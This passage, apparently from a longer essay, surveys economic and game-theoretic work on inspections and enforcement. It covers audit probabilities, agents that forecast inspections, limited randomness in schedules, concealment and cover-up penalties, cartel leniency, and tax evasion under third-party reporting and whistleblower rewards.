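The available staff must also be able to carry out audits at the announced probabilities. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets, such as managers who audit only their own teams. If only one manager can check three particular records, and can check only one at a time, the audit probabilities for those records cannot add up to more than 100%. The extended algorithm includes such limits, so each set of probabilities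 it recommends corresponds to a feasible schedule.

### Agents that settle on the worst outcome for the enforcer

At an inspection rate of exactly 20%, the agent in the running example does equally well by complying or violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent agent would do what the inspector prefers, which is a generous assumption about an adversary. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) instead assume a large number of agents who settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the enforcer whenever several are possible.

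The motivating case is Supplemental Security Income, a United States benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Applicants report their own assets, and the agency can check only some of the claims. In the model, the agency commits to an audit probability for each possible report, and applicants then decide what to report.

In one of their examples, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the larger payment gains 1 and pays a penalty of 4 if audited, so lying is profitable at any audit rate below 25%. At exactly 25%, any mixture of lying and honesty is an equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium for the agency, everyone who could lie does, and its payoff is 0.25. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the agency gets almost 1.875. The enforcer's payoff in the running example can drop in the same way, from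 close to −1 just above 20% to as low as −9 at exactly 20%.

Das and colleagues prove that in some of these games no audit policy is optimal, because the enforcer can always save a little more by moving closer to a limit. This matters little in practice, because their algorithm finds a policy within any chosen distance of that limit, and an enforcer that adds a small margin loses hardly anything even if its agents are as hostile as possible.

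They also asked whether the agency should adjust its audit rates after seeing the reports, for example by auditing claims of poverty more heavily when far more people than expected make them. Under their assumptions, this brings no gain over fixed rates. Applicants care only about the audit rates they finally face, so some set of fixed rates can produce any pattern of reporting that an adjustable policy can. This might reassure an enforcer that is bad at reading its agents, since it loses nothing by not trying to learn from their reports.

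The result depends on two assumptions in particular. First, penalties must not rise proportionally faster than the payments people can get by lying. Second, each applicant must be too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. The second assumption holds for people who apply for benefits, but not for an agent like the one big company in an inspector's district.

The agency may not know how many applicants of each kind there are, and the mix may change. For this case, Das and colleagues describe a learning procedure that tries policies from a limited set and increasingly favours those that have worked. Over many rounds, its average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. The procedure relies on applicants responding only to the current round's policy, so an agent could disrupt it by misbehaving early to mislead the enforcer.

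Like Becker, and unlike Tsebelis, they find that a heavier penalty can only help the enforcer, which can then audit proportionately less without changing the agents' incentives or its expected revenue from penalties.

### What a forecast costs the enforcer

An average inspection rate of 21% deters the agent only if the agent can never predict inspections better than by relying on that average. The agent will comply fully if and only if, on every occasion, it puts the chance of an inspection above 20% given everything it has noticed. The staffing pattern described earlier averages 30% but fails this condition on its quiet days. A quota also fails it once the inspector has used up the quota.

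Suppose the agent has a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not an inspection is coming. It might be based on a talkative employee or the inspectors' hotel bookings. If the enforcer inspects on 21 days out of 100, the forecast wrongly gives the all-clear on about 4 of those days and correctly gives it on about 63 of the other 79. The chance of an inspection after an all-clear is therefore only 6%. The agent violates on all-clear days, about two thirds of the total, and gains roughly 3.4 each time after expected sanctions. The enforcer's payoff falls to about −7.4.

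To restore deterrence, the enforcer has to inspect so often that the risk of inspection is above 20% even after an all-clear. With 50 inspections in 100 days, the forecast gives a false all-clear on 10 of the inspected days and a correct one on 40 of the other 50. The risk after an all-clear is then exactly 20%, so the required rate is just above 50%. In general, if the forecast is right with probability a, the odds of an inspection have to be a/(1 − a) times as high as they would be without the forecast.

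| Accuracy of the forecast | Inspection rate needed | Cost to the enforcer per occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 20% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 27% | 1.36 |
| 80% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 69% | 3.46 |
| 95% | 83% | 4.13 |
| 99% | 96% | 4.81 |

The enforcer needs little extra inspection to deter an agent with a mediocre forecast, but must inspect almost every day if the forecast is very good. Much of the extra inspection is wasted. At an inspection rate of 50%, the agent faces an 80% risk of inspection on days when the forecast warns of one, which is four times what deterrence requires. The enforcer cannot move the excess inspections to the all-clear days because it does not see the forecast. If it can find and remove the source of the forecast, it can return to a 21% inspection rate and save almost 1.5 per occasion.

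A heavier sanction can also make up for leaked information about inspections, provided that the agent's forecast is imperfect. With a sanction of 100, the agent complies whenever it sees more than a 5% risk of inspection, so inspecting about 17% of the time is enough to deter it even if it has a forecast that is 80% accurate. If the forecast is perfect, the enforcer has to inspect every time.

### How much secret randomness the enforcer needs

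An enforcer that leaks nothing can still be predictable if its schedule isn't really random. Suppose an inspectorate draws up 50 possible timetables for the year and picks one by lot. Nobody can say on 1 January which one it has picked, but an agent that has seen the list could probably work it out by spring from the inspections so far.

Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, measured how much such an agent gains when matching pennies is played for many rounds and the players have a limited supply of random bits, each the result of one fair coin toss. In the two-gate version, suppose the inspector has to guard the north or south gate on each of 100 nights but has only 20 random bits, enough for about a million different schedules. The smuggler knows how the inspector turns bits into schedules but does not know the bits.

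The smuggler begins with the full list of schedules and crosses out those that do not fit what the inspector has done so far. Each night he assumes that the inspector will do what most of the remaining schedules prescribe, and drives through the other gate. If he is wrong, he can cross out at least half of the remaining schedules. After at most 20 mistakes, only one schedule is left, and he gets through every night from then on. Budinich and Fortnow prove that this method wins him at least 0.8 per night on average, whereas a fully random inspector would hold him to zero.

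In general, a player who lacks a fraction γ of the random bits needed for n rounds can lose an average of γ per round to an opponent who reasons in this way. An approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than γ per round by changing strategy, exists if and only if both have at least (1 − γ)n bits.

The conclusion applies beyond matching pennies. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018), Neyman and Okada showed in 2000 that in every repeated two-player zero-sum game, a player can win an amount proportional to the opponent's shortage of randomness. Hubáček and colleagues showed that some games that are not zero-sum also require at least n times as much randomness for n rounds as for one. This holds whenever no equilibrium of the single round gives any player more than the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff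 that the others can force on that player.

The inspection game without commitment meets this condition. Its equilibrium gives the agent 0 and the enforcer −5, and neither can force the other below those payoffs. A committed enforcer is in a similar position if it wants to inspect only slightly more than 20% of the time, because it has to keep the agent uncertain every day. Without randomness, it would have to inspect every day to leave the agent no safe opportunity.

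In other games, a few random bits are enough for any number of rounds. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which both players earn 3 per round by cooperating, and either can punish the other by holding them to −3. The players can cooperate predictably in every round except the last, when each tosses one coin. Neither exploits the other's predictability, because they would lose more from the punishment than they gained. This works only if the game has an equilibrium that gives each player more than the minmax payoff, so that each has something to lose. The inspection game has no such equilibrium.

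The amount of randomness required is small. A daily draw with a 20% chance of inspection contains about 0.72 bits, so a year of 250 working days takes about 180 bits, which any computer can collect almost instantly. These theorems therefore give less reason to worry about obtaining randomness than about habits that use very little of it, such as rotating between a few standard timetables or letting a manager choose dates that feel random.

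An enforcer might also stretch a small supply of random bits with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. The smuggler's method still works in principle, because the seed determines the whole sequence. But he would have to keep track of every seed that fits what he has seen, and the number of seeds grows exponentially with their length. Budinich and Fortnow show that if both players are limited to polynomial-time computations, whose running time grows moderately with n, they can come very close to equilibrium with far fewer than n random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and Hubáček and colleagues describe their existence as the major open problem of cryptography.

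They also show that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could learn an opponent's seed from its behaviour and use the seed to gain an advantage in any repeated zero-sum game where the players need to randomise. They can guarantee only a small advantage, because their proof relies on outguessing the opponent in a single round. They leave open how much more an efficient player could win.

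The protection that a generator offers therefore depends on how much computing power the agent has. Budinich and Fortnow give a version of the result in which the number of random bits one player needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It requires that the opponent's computing time have a fixed limit and that the player with few bits be able to compute for longer than that limit. A regulator with a modest computer may be unable to out-compute a wealthy, technically capable firm that it inspects.

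The enforcer also cannot rely on testing its own schedule for patterns. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, give the example of the whole numbers written in binary, one after another: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. In the long run, every block of digits appears in this sequence as often as it would in a series of coin tosses, so the sequence passes any test that only counts frequencies. But anyone who recognises it can predict it perfectly. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that randomising one's own moves is easy, but recognising when an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. If the agent is better at finding patterns than the enforcer, it may be able to predict a schedule that passes every test the enforcer knows.

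A seed also makes a leak more serious. An agent that obtains the seed learns the date of every inspection for as long as the enforcer keeps using it, while one that bribes a clerk for the result of this morning's draw learns only about today. An enforcer that draws fresh random bits each morning avoids this danger and does not have to guess how much computing power the agent has.

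## The view that concealment defeats heavy penalties

An enforcer that picks its inspection dates at random each morning can stop an agent from learning when inspectors will come, but the agent can still try to make sure they find nothing. For example, a firm that doesn't know when its next audit is due can shred documents all year.

Becker's model leaves out spending to avoid detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added it and found that the best fine may then be lower than the highest possible one. In *Detection Avoidance* (2006), the law professor Chris Sanchirico built a wider argument on the same idea. Sanchirico argues that a heavier sanction discourages violations but also gives people who still commit them more reason to cover them up. If the sanction is $1,000,000, a violator who cares only about average payoffs will pay up to $10,000 for each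 percentage point off the chance of detection, and up to $20,000 if the sanction doubles.

Covering up often takes a lot of money, time or effort. Sanchirico describes companies that hire outside auditors to check that their employees are destroying old documents, and a chip manufacturer, Rambus, that allegedly held an annual "shred day". Other firms tell staff not to put things in writing, and then work less well because nobody can remember what they decided in meetings. Even lying takes work, since a liar who wants to get away with it has to check the story against everything an investigator might check.

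### Gradual concealment

How much damage concealment does to deterrence depends on what the agent's money buys. Suppose that spending e on concealment cuts the discovery probability from 1 to 1/(1 + e). The first unit halves it, the second brings it down to a third, and it never reaches zero. With a selection probability a and a sanction S, an agent that violates expects to lose

e + aS/(1 + e).

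An extra unit of concealment is worth buying as long as it reduces the expected sanction by more than 1. That stops being true when 1 + e equals the square root of aS. (If aS is below 1, concealment isn't worth buying at all.) The agent's lowest possible total cost is therefore

2√(aS) − 1.

If the agent gains 5 from a violation, it complies once the expected cost of violating, including concealment, exceeds 5. This happens when the inspection rate times the sanction, aS, is above 9. With a sanction of 25, the enforcer has to inspect more than 36% of the time, compared with 20% if the agent could hide nothing. At 36%, a violator would spend 2 on concealment, and an inspection would find the violation only a third of the time.

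The next table shows what happens to an agent that violates while the enforcer inspects 20% of the time.

| Sanction | Spending on concealment | Detection probability | Total cost of violating | Cost without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.24 | 8.9% | 3.47 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 6.3% | 5.32 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.47 | 4.5% | 7.94 | 20 |
| 400 | 7.94 | 2.2% | 16.89 | 80 |

Heavier sanctions still deter, but with diminishing effect. Quadrupling the sanction halves the detection probability and only about doubles the expected loss from violating. Sanchirico explains that the loss keeps rising because a violator who has already chosen the best amount of concealment gains almost nothing by adjusting it slightly. A small increase in the sanction therefore adds to the loss by that increase times the current detection probability. Since the detection probability falls as the sanction grows, each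 further increase adds less.

Concealment also protects large violations better than small ones. An agent that would gain 10 from a violation complies only if aS exceeds about 30, compared with 10 without concealment.

An agent that knows what inspectors overlook conceals more with the same resources. The required inspection rate is very sensitive to this advantage, as the next table shows for a gain of 5 and a sanction of 25.

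| Effect of each unit spent on concealment | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half as much as above | 24.5% |
| As above | 36% |
| Twice as much | 60.5% |
| Four times as much | Not even 100% is enough |

In the last row, an agent that is inspected every time expects to lose only 4.75. A somewhat heavier sanction, above about 27.6, would deter it.

### Complete concealment

Now suppose the agent can pay 3 to make a violation impossible to discover, for instance by routing money through a country that shares no records. Violating then never costs more than 3, so an agent that gains 5 from it always keeps at least 2. Violating remains profitable even if the sanction rises to 2,500 or inspections happen every day.

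When concealment is gradual, some risk of discovery remains even after the agent has spent as much as the violation is worth. An agent with a gain of 5 will never spend more than 5 on concealment, which leaves a discovery probability of at least one in six. A large enough sanction can always make that risk unacceptable. Complete concealment removes the risk, so a larger sanction doesn't increase the expected penalty.

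The line between complete and partial concealment is less sharp in practice because agents have limited wealth. If paying 3 removed 99% of the discovery probability instead of all of it, an enforcer inspecting 20% of the time would need a sanction above 1,000. An agent with assets of 100 could not pay that, so the remaining 1% would not deter it.

A heavier sanction can even increase violations if concealment is a one-off purchase. Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, gives the reasoning. Once an offender has paid for a device, the money is gone, and each further offence is cheaper than before. Imagine a driver who gains 5 by speeding on 10 urgent trips and 2 on 20 ordinary ones. Police check 20% of trips, and a perfect radar jammer costs 85. If the fine is 20, the expected fine is 4 per trip, so the driver speeds only on the urgent trips and comes out 10 ahead.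 If the fine rises to 24, speeding on those trips earns only 2 in total. Buying the jammer and speeding on all 30 trips now earns 5. The higher fine has tripled the amount of speeding. (Data on tax evasion, which come later, bear on a similar model with fixed costs.)

Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show more generally that either heavier punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can hide. They recommend making the legal alternatives more attractive, which reduces both crime and concealment. If the agent in the running example had to give up a legal activity worth a little over 2 to violate, its net gain from violating would fall below 3. Complete concealment would then not be worthwhile, and sanctions would work again. With gradual concealment, a legal alternative worth 2 would lower the required inspection rate from 36% to 16%. Tsebelis found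 that rewards for compliance do not reduce violations, but that result assumes an enforcer who responds by inspecting less.

### Whether the highest fine is still the best

Becker could treat enormous fines as almost free because someone receives the money. Malik's result is that a fine has a real cost if it causes more hiding, because nobody receives what an offender spends on concealment.

This doesn't always rule out Becker's proposal to inspect less often and impose larger fines. With the gradual concealment above, the agent's spending depends only on aS, the inspection rate times the sanction. Inspecting 36% of the time with a sanction of 25 therefore has the same effect as inspecting 9% of the time with a sanction of 100. Violators hide as much in both cases, so the enforcer may as well inspect less often, which is cheaper.

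Replacing inspections with heavier sanctions fails when concealment responds more to the size of the sanction than to the number of inspections. Suppose a violation gains the agent 5, and each unit it spends on concealment lowers the detection probability by three percentage points, whatever the starting level. At a sanction of 25, each unit spent reduces the expected penalty by only 0.75, so the agent doesn't conceal, and a detection probability just above 20% deters it. If the enforcer doubles the sanction and halves its inspections, each unit reduces the expected penalty by 1.5. The agent then spends about 3.3 to remove the whole risk and violates at a profit of 1.7. However heavy the sanction, the enforcer can't go below 15% inspection without losing deterrence, because the agent could then remove the whole risk for less than 5.

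Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, considers the opposite case, in which offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often sanctions are imposed than to how severe they are. Langlais finds that the maximum fine then remains the best one, but that even in this case tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes.

Malik also found that the resources offenders spend on concealment give society a reason to treat offenders differently when it does not want to deter every offence. In the extreme case Sanchirico describes, a court that could see what each offender gained could impose the largest possible fine on those who gained less than the harm they caused, and none on the others. The fine would deter the first group, and the second would have no reason to conceal their offences. But Sanchirico notes that offenders would then hide the facts that put them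 in the first group.

Two replies defend maximum sanctions in particular settings. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that Malik's conclusion holds only when the punishment is a fine. Prison costs the public money as well as harming the offender, so society may prefer offenders to bear part of their punishment as spending on concealment. Suppose a prison term that hurts the agent by 25 also costs the public 25. At 20% inspection, gradual concealment cuts the public's expected cost per violation by 55%, from 5 to 2.24, but cuts the agent's total loss by only 31%, from 5 to 3.47. Tabbach concludes that if prison is the only punishment, sentences should still be as long as possible.

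The other reply, from Langlais (2007) in *Too much or not enough crimes?*, considers criminals who do nothing to avoid arrest but put their illegal gains out of reach in case they are caught. In that model, the best fine is always the maximum, but raising the maximum may either increase or decrease the number of crimes.

Both replies are about which policy costs society least. Neither helps an enforcer whose agent can buy complete concealment for 3.

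### Punishing the cover-up

An obvious response is to punish concealment as well. American lawmakers did this after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, in which Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents as regulators began to investigate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 widened the definition of obstruction of justice and led to longer sentences for it.

Sanchirico's main objection is that violators can cover up a cover-up, and each new penalty gives them a reason to hide whatever it punishes. The rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, then lied at her perjury trial about having lied. The bank Morgan Stanley withheld emails in a fraud case, and when the court ordered it to produce documents about the withholding, it withheld those too.

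In the running example, suppose the enforcer has a 10% chance of discovering that the agent bought complete concealment, and punishes the purchase with a sanction of 30. This adds 3 to the expected cost of violating, bringing it to 6, so the agent complies. But if the agent can hide the purchase for less than 2, violating becomes profitable again.

Fining every layer of cover-up equally doesn't stop higher fines from encouraging concealment. Sanchirico imagines a fine of $400,000 for any cover-up, whether of the original violation or of an earlier cover-up. Spending another $1,000 on hiding a cover-up reduces the risk of a fine for it by two percentage points, but adds a one-point risk that the authorities discover the extra hiding. The net reduction of one point saves the violator $4,000 in expected fines. Raising the fine to $1,000,000 increases that saving to $10,000, so the violator has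 more reason to hide.

In theory, penalties that rose with every layer of concealment would work, for example $400,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,600,000, but no court could reliably tell a third layer from a fifth. In practice, the added penalty shrinks with each layer. As Sanchirico read the federal sentencing guidelines at the time, obstruction carried about 18 months in prison for a first offender, obstructing the obstruction case added about six, and anything further added nothing. Judges also punish cover-ups by making the original violation easier to prove. This too penalizes the cover-up less than the violation, because a higher chance of a penalty is always milder than the penalty itself.

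The regress is less damaging than it sounds. Sanchirico concedes that a penalty that reduces the first cover-up also reduces the need for a second, so the net effect could go either way. Penalties for concealment also make the original violation less attractive, but they can at most restore the deterrence that concealment removed, because a violator can always hide nothing and risk the original sanction. With a 20% inspection rate and a sanction of 25, they can raise the agent's cost from 3.47 to at most 5.

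Stanley is more optimistic about cases where an enforcer can easily see how much a caught violator hid, as when a speeding driver has a radar detector on the dashboard. The penalty should then depend on the concealment. In the running example with gradual concealment, the enforcer could keep the sanction at 25 for an open violation and raise it to slightly over 45 for a concealed one. Hiding would then never reduce the agent's total cost below 5, and inspecting just over 20% of the time would again be enough.

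Stanley suggests taxing or banning devices that are hard to spot and have no honest use. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, likewise find that regulating concealment in advance, where feasible, weakens the incentive to conceal. Such regulation often isn't feasible. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* points out that the law can't punish people for never creating incriminating evidence or for defending themselves vigorously in court. Deterring some kinds of concealment may therefore fail to reduce concealment overall.

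### A penalty that grows with the hiding place

In *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, Alex Raskolnikov (2006) argues that when every violation carries the same penalty, rational taxpayers choose the ones that are hardest to find. A false deduction is much less conspicuous among large genuine ones. Raskolnikov therefore proposes an added penalty equal to a fraction of the genuine amount on the same line of the tax return. This would penalise well-hidden violations more heavily without requiring proof that the taxpayer hid them.

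Suppose a false travel expense saves a taxpayer 5 and the authority audits 40% of returns. The ordinary penalty is 25, and the extra penalty is half of the taxpayer's genuine travel expenses. Auditors would spot the false item 60% of the time for a taxpayer with genuine travel expenses of 20, and 10% of the time for one with 240.

| | Genuine expenses of 20 | Genuine expenses of 240 |
|---|---|---|
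| Discovery probability | 60% | 10% |
| Expected sanction, ordinary penalty only | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Total penalty with the addition | 35 | 145 |
| Expected sanction with the addition | 8.4 | 5.8 |

Only the first taxpayer complies under the ordinary penalty, but both comply once the addition is included. The authority does not need to know how good either hiding place is, because the tax return already contains the number used to set the penalty. This is an advantage for an enforcer that understands concealment less well than the agent does.

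The proposal works only where a false item is hard to find because the genuine item is large. An agent with a better way to hide a false expense, such as a forged receipt that auditors accept, can claim it on a line with few genuine expenses and face almost no extra penalty. Raskolnikov expects the proposal to do more against aggressive tax avoidance than against outright evasion.

### Making concealment less effective

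Sanchirico recommends designing investigations so that concealment is less effective. A steel vault discourages bank robbery by making it harder, without a longer prison sentence. Similarly, a well-designed investigation makes lying and shredding documents less useful. Because this approach adds no penalty for concealment, it gives people no new reason to hide what they did to conceal their wrongdoing.

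Many ordinary rules of evidence already do this. Witnesses generally have to answer from memory, while the lawyer questioning them can use notes and software that compares each answer with earlier ones. Witnesses do not see the questions in advance, and the questioner can drop a topic that the witness has clearly rehearsed and press on one where the witness seems unsure. Long sessions tire the witness, while questioners can take turns. These conditions are hard on honest witnesses too, but Sanchirico argues that they are harder on liars, who have more to keep track of.

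Other methods exploit mistrust between accomplices. Prosecutors offer immunity or lighter sentences to those who testify, and tax authorities pay informants. An employee told to shred documents then has a reason to keep copies to trade later.

Sanchirico warns that making concealment harder may not reduce it, because violators may respond by putting more effort into it. In the gradual case, suppose aS is 9 and an agent with a gain of 10 spends 2 on concealment. If each unit of that spending becomes half as effective, the agent still violates and spends 2.24. Its total cost rises from 5 to about 6.5, so deterrence is stronger, but more money is wasted on concealment. If each unit becomes a tenth as effective, the agent stops hiding altogether.

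The methods also cost public money and create opportunities for abuse. Their reliance on the other side's weaknesses is a more serious limitation here. They work well against a witness who forgets details, fails to anticipate questions and can't trust colleagues. An agent that predicts its questioners accurately, tells a consistent story and needs no accomplices would give investigators far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

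Robert Innes suggested letting violators confess in return for a penalty slightly below what they would expect to lose by hiding. If violators who hide lose 3.47 on average, the enforcer could charge 3.4 to anyone who confesses. Violators would stop spending on concealment, and deterrence would barely change. Sanchirico replied that the enforcer doesn't know how good each violator is at hiding. An expert who expects to lose only 1 will not pay 3.4, and charging everyone less than 1 would remove most of the deterrence for the rest. Violators might also confess to a minor violation to distract from a serious one. The violations companies reported under a US Environmental Protection Agency self-disclosure programme were disproportionately minor.

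### Cartels and leniency

Competition authorities rely heavily on mistrust between accomplices. Under a leniency programme, a firm that reports its own price-fixing cartel pays a reduced fine or none. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge*, built a model in which higher fines, combined with such a programme, can increase the overcharge, the amount by which the cartel's price exceeds the competitive one.

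In the model, the firms choose an overcharge together and can pay to reduce the chance of detection. Each firm stays in the cartel only while membership is worth more to it than reporting the others. A higher fine makes membership less valuable, so the firms have to spend more on secrecy to stop one another from reporting. Because detection is then less likely, they risk a larger overcharge.

This happens only if the fine rises by the same amount whatever the overcharge. If it rises more for larger overcharges, the cartel charges less. The perverse effect is also weaker if firms keep their illegal profits after detection, because a larger overcharge then gives each firm more reason to take the money and report. Without a leniency programme, higher fines always reduce the overcharge in this model, because they make the cartel less stable and it has to keep prices low enough that no member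 gains by undercutting the others.

The result is theoretical, though cartels do try to hide. Jensen and colleagues cite reports of members using encrypted messages and unregistered phones, keeping secretaries uninformed and meeting in Switzerland. The model suggests a weakness in Sanchirico's proposal, since accomplices who foresee the temptation to inform can plan around it. They may even use the programme against each other, by agreeing that all will report as soon as one cheats.

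### Arms races

Enforcers can also invest in detection. In *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud*, Baha (2022) models a long contest between a defender, such as a company protecting its data, and an attacker who steals it. The attacker can pay for a technique that makes theft undetectable, and the defender can pay for a new method that detects it again. Whoever invested last has the advantage. The attacker knows who that is, but the defender has to infer it from the time since the last detection.

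If undetectability is worth little compared with its cost, neither side invests and the defender can always detect attacks. Heavier penalties make undetectability more valuable, and above some level they start an arms race. The defender then has to buy new detection methods more often, and the average amount of theft can go up. Baha concludes that there is a limit to how much deterrence an enforcer can achieve. Where detection methods are expensive and hiding is cheap, the enforcer may do better to keep penalties low enough that the attacker does not try to hide.

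The model also gives a reason to prefer frequent monitoring to heavy penalties. Halving the penalty and doubling the monitoring rate leaves a detectable attacker's expected punishment unchanged. But the defender now catches detectable attacks twice as often, so when detections stop, it can infer sooner that the attacker has found a way to hide. It then responds faster, which makes hiding less worthwhile. Becker's enforcer would instead raise the penalty and monitor less, because inspections in Becker's model serve only to deliver punishments.

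### Experiments with paid concealment

Experimenters have rarely let people pay to avoid detection. In laboratory sessions at the University of Konstanz in 2010 and the University of Potsdam in 2024, students could take points from another participant. Those who did faced a 25% chance of being detected and fined twice the amount taken, but they could pay to lower that chance to as little as 5%.

Each percentage point of reduced risk cost exactly as much as it saved in expected fines, so a taker who cared only about average earnings had no reason to buy any. Most takers bought some anyway. In the larger Potsdam experiment, with 228 participants, half took the points, and on average they paid enough to cut their risk to about 14%. Participants' stated tolerance for risk did not predict how much they paid, although dislike of risk would be the usual explanation. They also rated buying the maximum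 protection almost as inappropriate as taking the points.

The experiments varied who received the fine and, in Konstanz, whether the enforcer played a part in detection. Neither change had a consistent effect on concealment. The experiments kept the fine at a fixed proportion of the amount taken, so they did not test whether a heavier fine makes people hide more.

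## The view that enforcers should change what they can see

Every enforcer described so far has to get most of its evidence from the agent's own premises, papers or staff. A fourth group of theorists, many of them tax economists, thinks enforcers should get more of their evidence from other sources, and get it before anyone suspects a violation. An employee who predicts audits perfectly and forges receipts well still can't hide a salary that her employer has already reported to the tax authority. Sanchirico's advice to design investigations so that lying works badly has a similar aim, but it applies once an investigation is under way.

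### Reports from employers and banks

In rich countries, the tax authority's computers compare what people declare with reports from their employers and banks, and a mismatch usually leads to an audit. Denmark also sends people returns with the reported figures already filled in.

For income that someone else reports, the selection probability is close to 1, because comparing two numbers takes almost no effort. The discovery probability is also close to 1, because the authority already has the true figure. In the running example, a sanction slightly above 5 would then deter a gain of 5. The agent gains nothing by forecasting inspections, since it already knows the check will happen.

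Cheaper inspections also help an enforcer that cannot commit. If a computer cuts the cost of an inspection from 5 to 0.05, the violation rate in Tsebelis's inspection game falls from 50% to 0.5%.

Tax data fit this view well. According to a 2012 study by the US Internal Revenue Service, Americans evade tax on 56% of personal income when others report little or none of it to the agency, and on less than 5% when others report a lot of it.

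The best test is *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. Random selection matters because ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns and so reveal little about other filers. The auditors found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties but substantial evasion on self-reported income.

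The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed how much third-party-reported income people declared, which was already almost all of it.

These results count against the idea that Danes pay their taxes mainly because they are honest. Honest people would declare both kinds of income, and would not declare more of one kind after a threat. Self-employed people may be more willing to cheat than employees, which would explain some of the difference in evasion but not why the threats worked only on self-reported income.

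### Why a false report needs accomplices

An employer and a worker could agree to report a low wage and share the tax they save. In *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) accept that third-party reporting would achieve nothing if people could collude like this without friction, but they use a model to explain why people usually can't.

Sometimes the two sides of a transaction want to misreport it in opposite directions. Firms deduct wages from their taxable profits, so if the authority can already see a firm's sales and purchases, each pound of wages the firm leaves unreported adds a pound to its taxable profit. Value-added tax creates a similar conflict because firms pay it on their sales minus their purchases. A seller wants to report a low price, while a business customer wants to report a high one. In Chile, random audit threats had much less effect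 on transactions that both buyer and seller had reported. The conflict disappears at the final sale, because a shopper cannot deduct the purchase and doesn't care what the shop reports.

A firm that can hide its sales as well has no such conflict with its workers, and everyone in it gains from cheating. Kleven and colleagues show that if all the employees could bind themselves never to tell, the firm would report no wages. A large firm can't do this because it needs accurate records to plan production, pay people and borrow money. It may keep a false set of books for the tax authority, but many employees will see the true set.

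Any of these employees might reveal the truth because of a quarrel, a guilty conscience or a simple mistake. If each of N people does so with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that the authority finds out is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The next table applies this to the running example, with a 1% chance for each person and no inspections at all unless somebody talks.

| People who know | Chance that someone reveals the violation | Expected sanction |
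|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 4.6 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.8 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 24.8 |

With a gain of 5, the agent complies once 23 people know. Low fines and rare audits could therefore produce high compliance, which Allingham and Sandmo's basic model cannot explain.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each person's chance of talking is independent of the others'. A firm that hires for loyalty or frightens its staff reduces the risk from all of them at once. If each person had only a 0.1% chance of talking, deterring the firm would take 224 people instead of 23.

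The firm can also limit how many people know. Kleven and colleagues consider a firm in which only the employees whose pay it misreports know about the cheating. It will misreport pay for only a few employees, and will choose the best paid, because each accomplice adds the same risk but a highly paid one saves more tax. With a 1% risk per person, a firm in the running example could include at most 22, whether it employed 50 people or 10,000. In a large firm, their pay would be a tiny share of the wage bill. But the same reasoning explains why large companies that evade tax tend to use illegal shelters, which can save a lot of money and which only a few accountants have to understand.

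An agent that needs no accomplices is the extreme case. Kleven and colleagues note that if the government can learn the truth only from insiders, and there is only one insider, no system of rewards will make that person reveal it. Information about such an agent has to come from those it deals with, such as its bank, customers and suppliers.

There is some evidence that firm size matters as the model predicts. When the Danish tax authority audited randomly chosen firms, it found much less evasion in those with more employees. Auditors detected an evasion rate of 4.7% in firms with no employees, and Kleven and colleagues think the true rate was much higher because audits of small informal businesses miss a lot of the evasion. They also traced tax revenue in 14 rich countries over a century or more. It was typically below 10% of national income until about a hundred years ago and is now between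 35% and 50%. Taxes that depend on third-party information account for the whole increase. Both patterns fit the model, but large firms differ from small ones in many ways besides the number of potential informers, and modern economies also differ from those of 1900 in many other ways.

### Paying people to tell

A government can pay insiders to report wrongdoing instead of waiting for a quarrel or a mistake to expose it. The US Internal Revenue Service pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it recovers when they expose tax evasion of more than $2 million.

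Suppose ten employees each evade 10 in tax, and the fine equals the evaded tax. If one of them informs the authority, it recovers 200 in tax and fines. With a 15% reward, the whistleblower receives 30 and owes 20, for a profit of 10. In a firm of five, the authority would recover only 100, and the reward of 15 would not cover the 20 the whistleblower owes.

In general, an employee stays silent only if their own share of the evaded tax is at least as large as the reward rate. Since the shares add up to 100%, at most six people can keep the secret if the reward is 15%, and at most three if it is 30%. Kleven and colleagues conclude that if everyone knows about the cheating, a firm with more employees than 1 divided by the reward rate can't evade any tax. The size of the fine doesn't change this result, because a higher fine increases the reward and the whistleblower's own bill in the same proportion.

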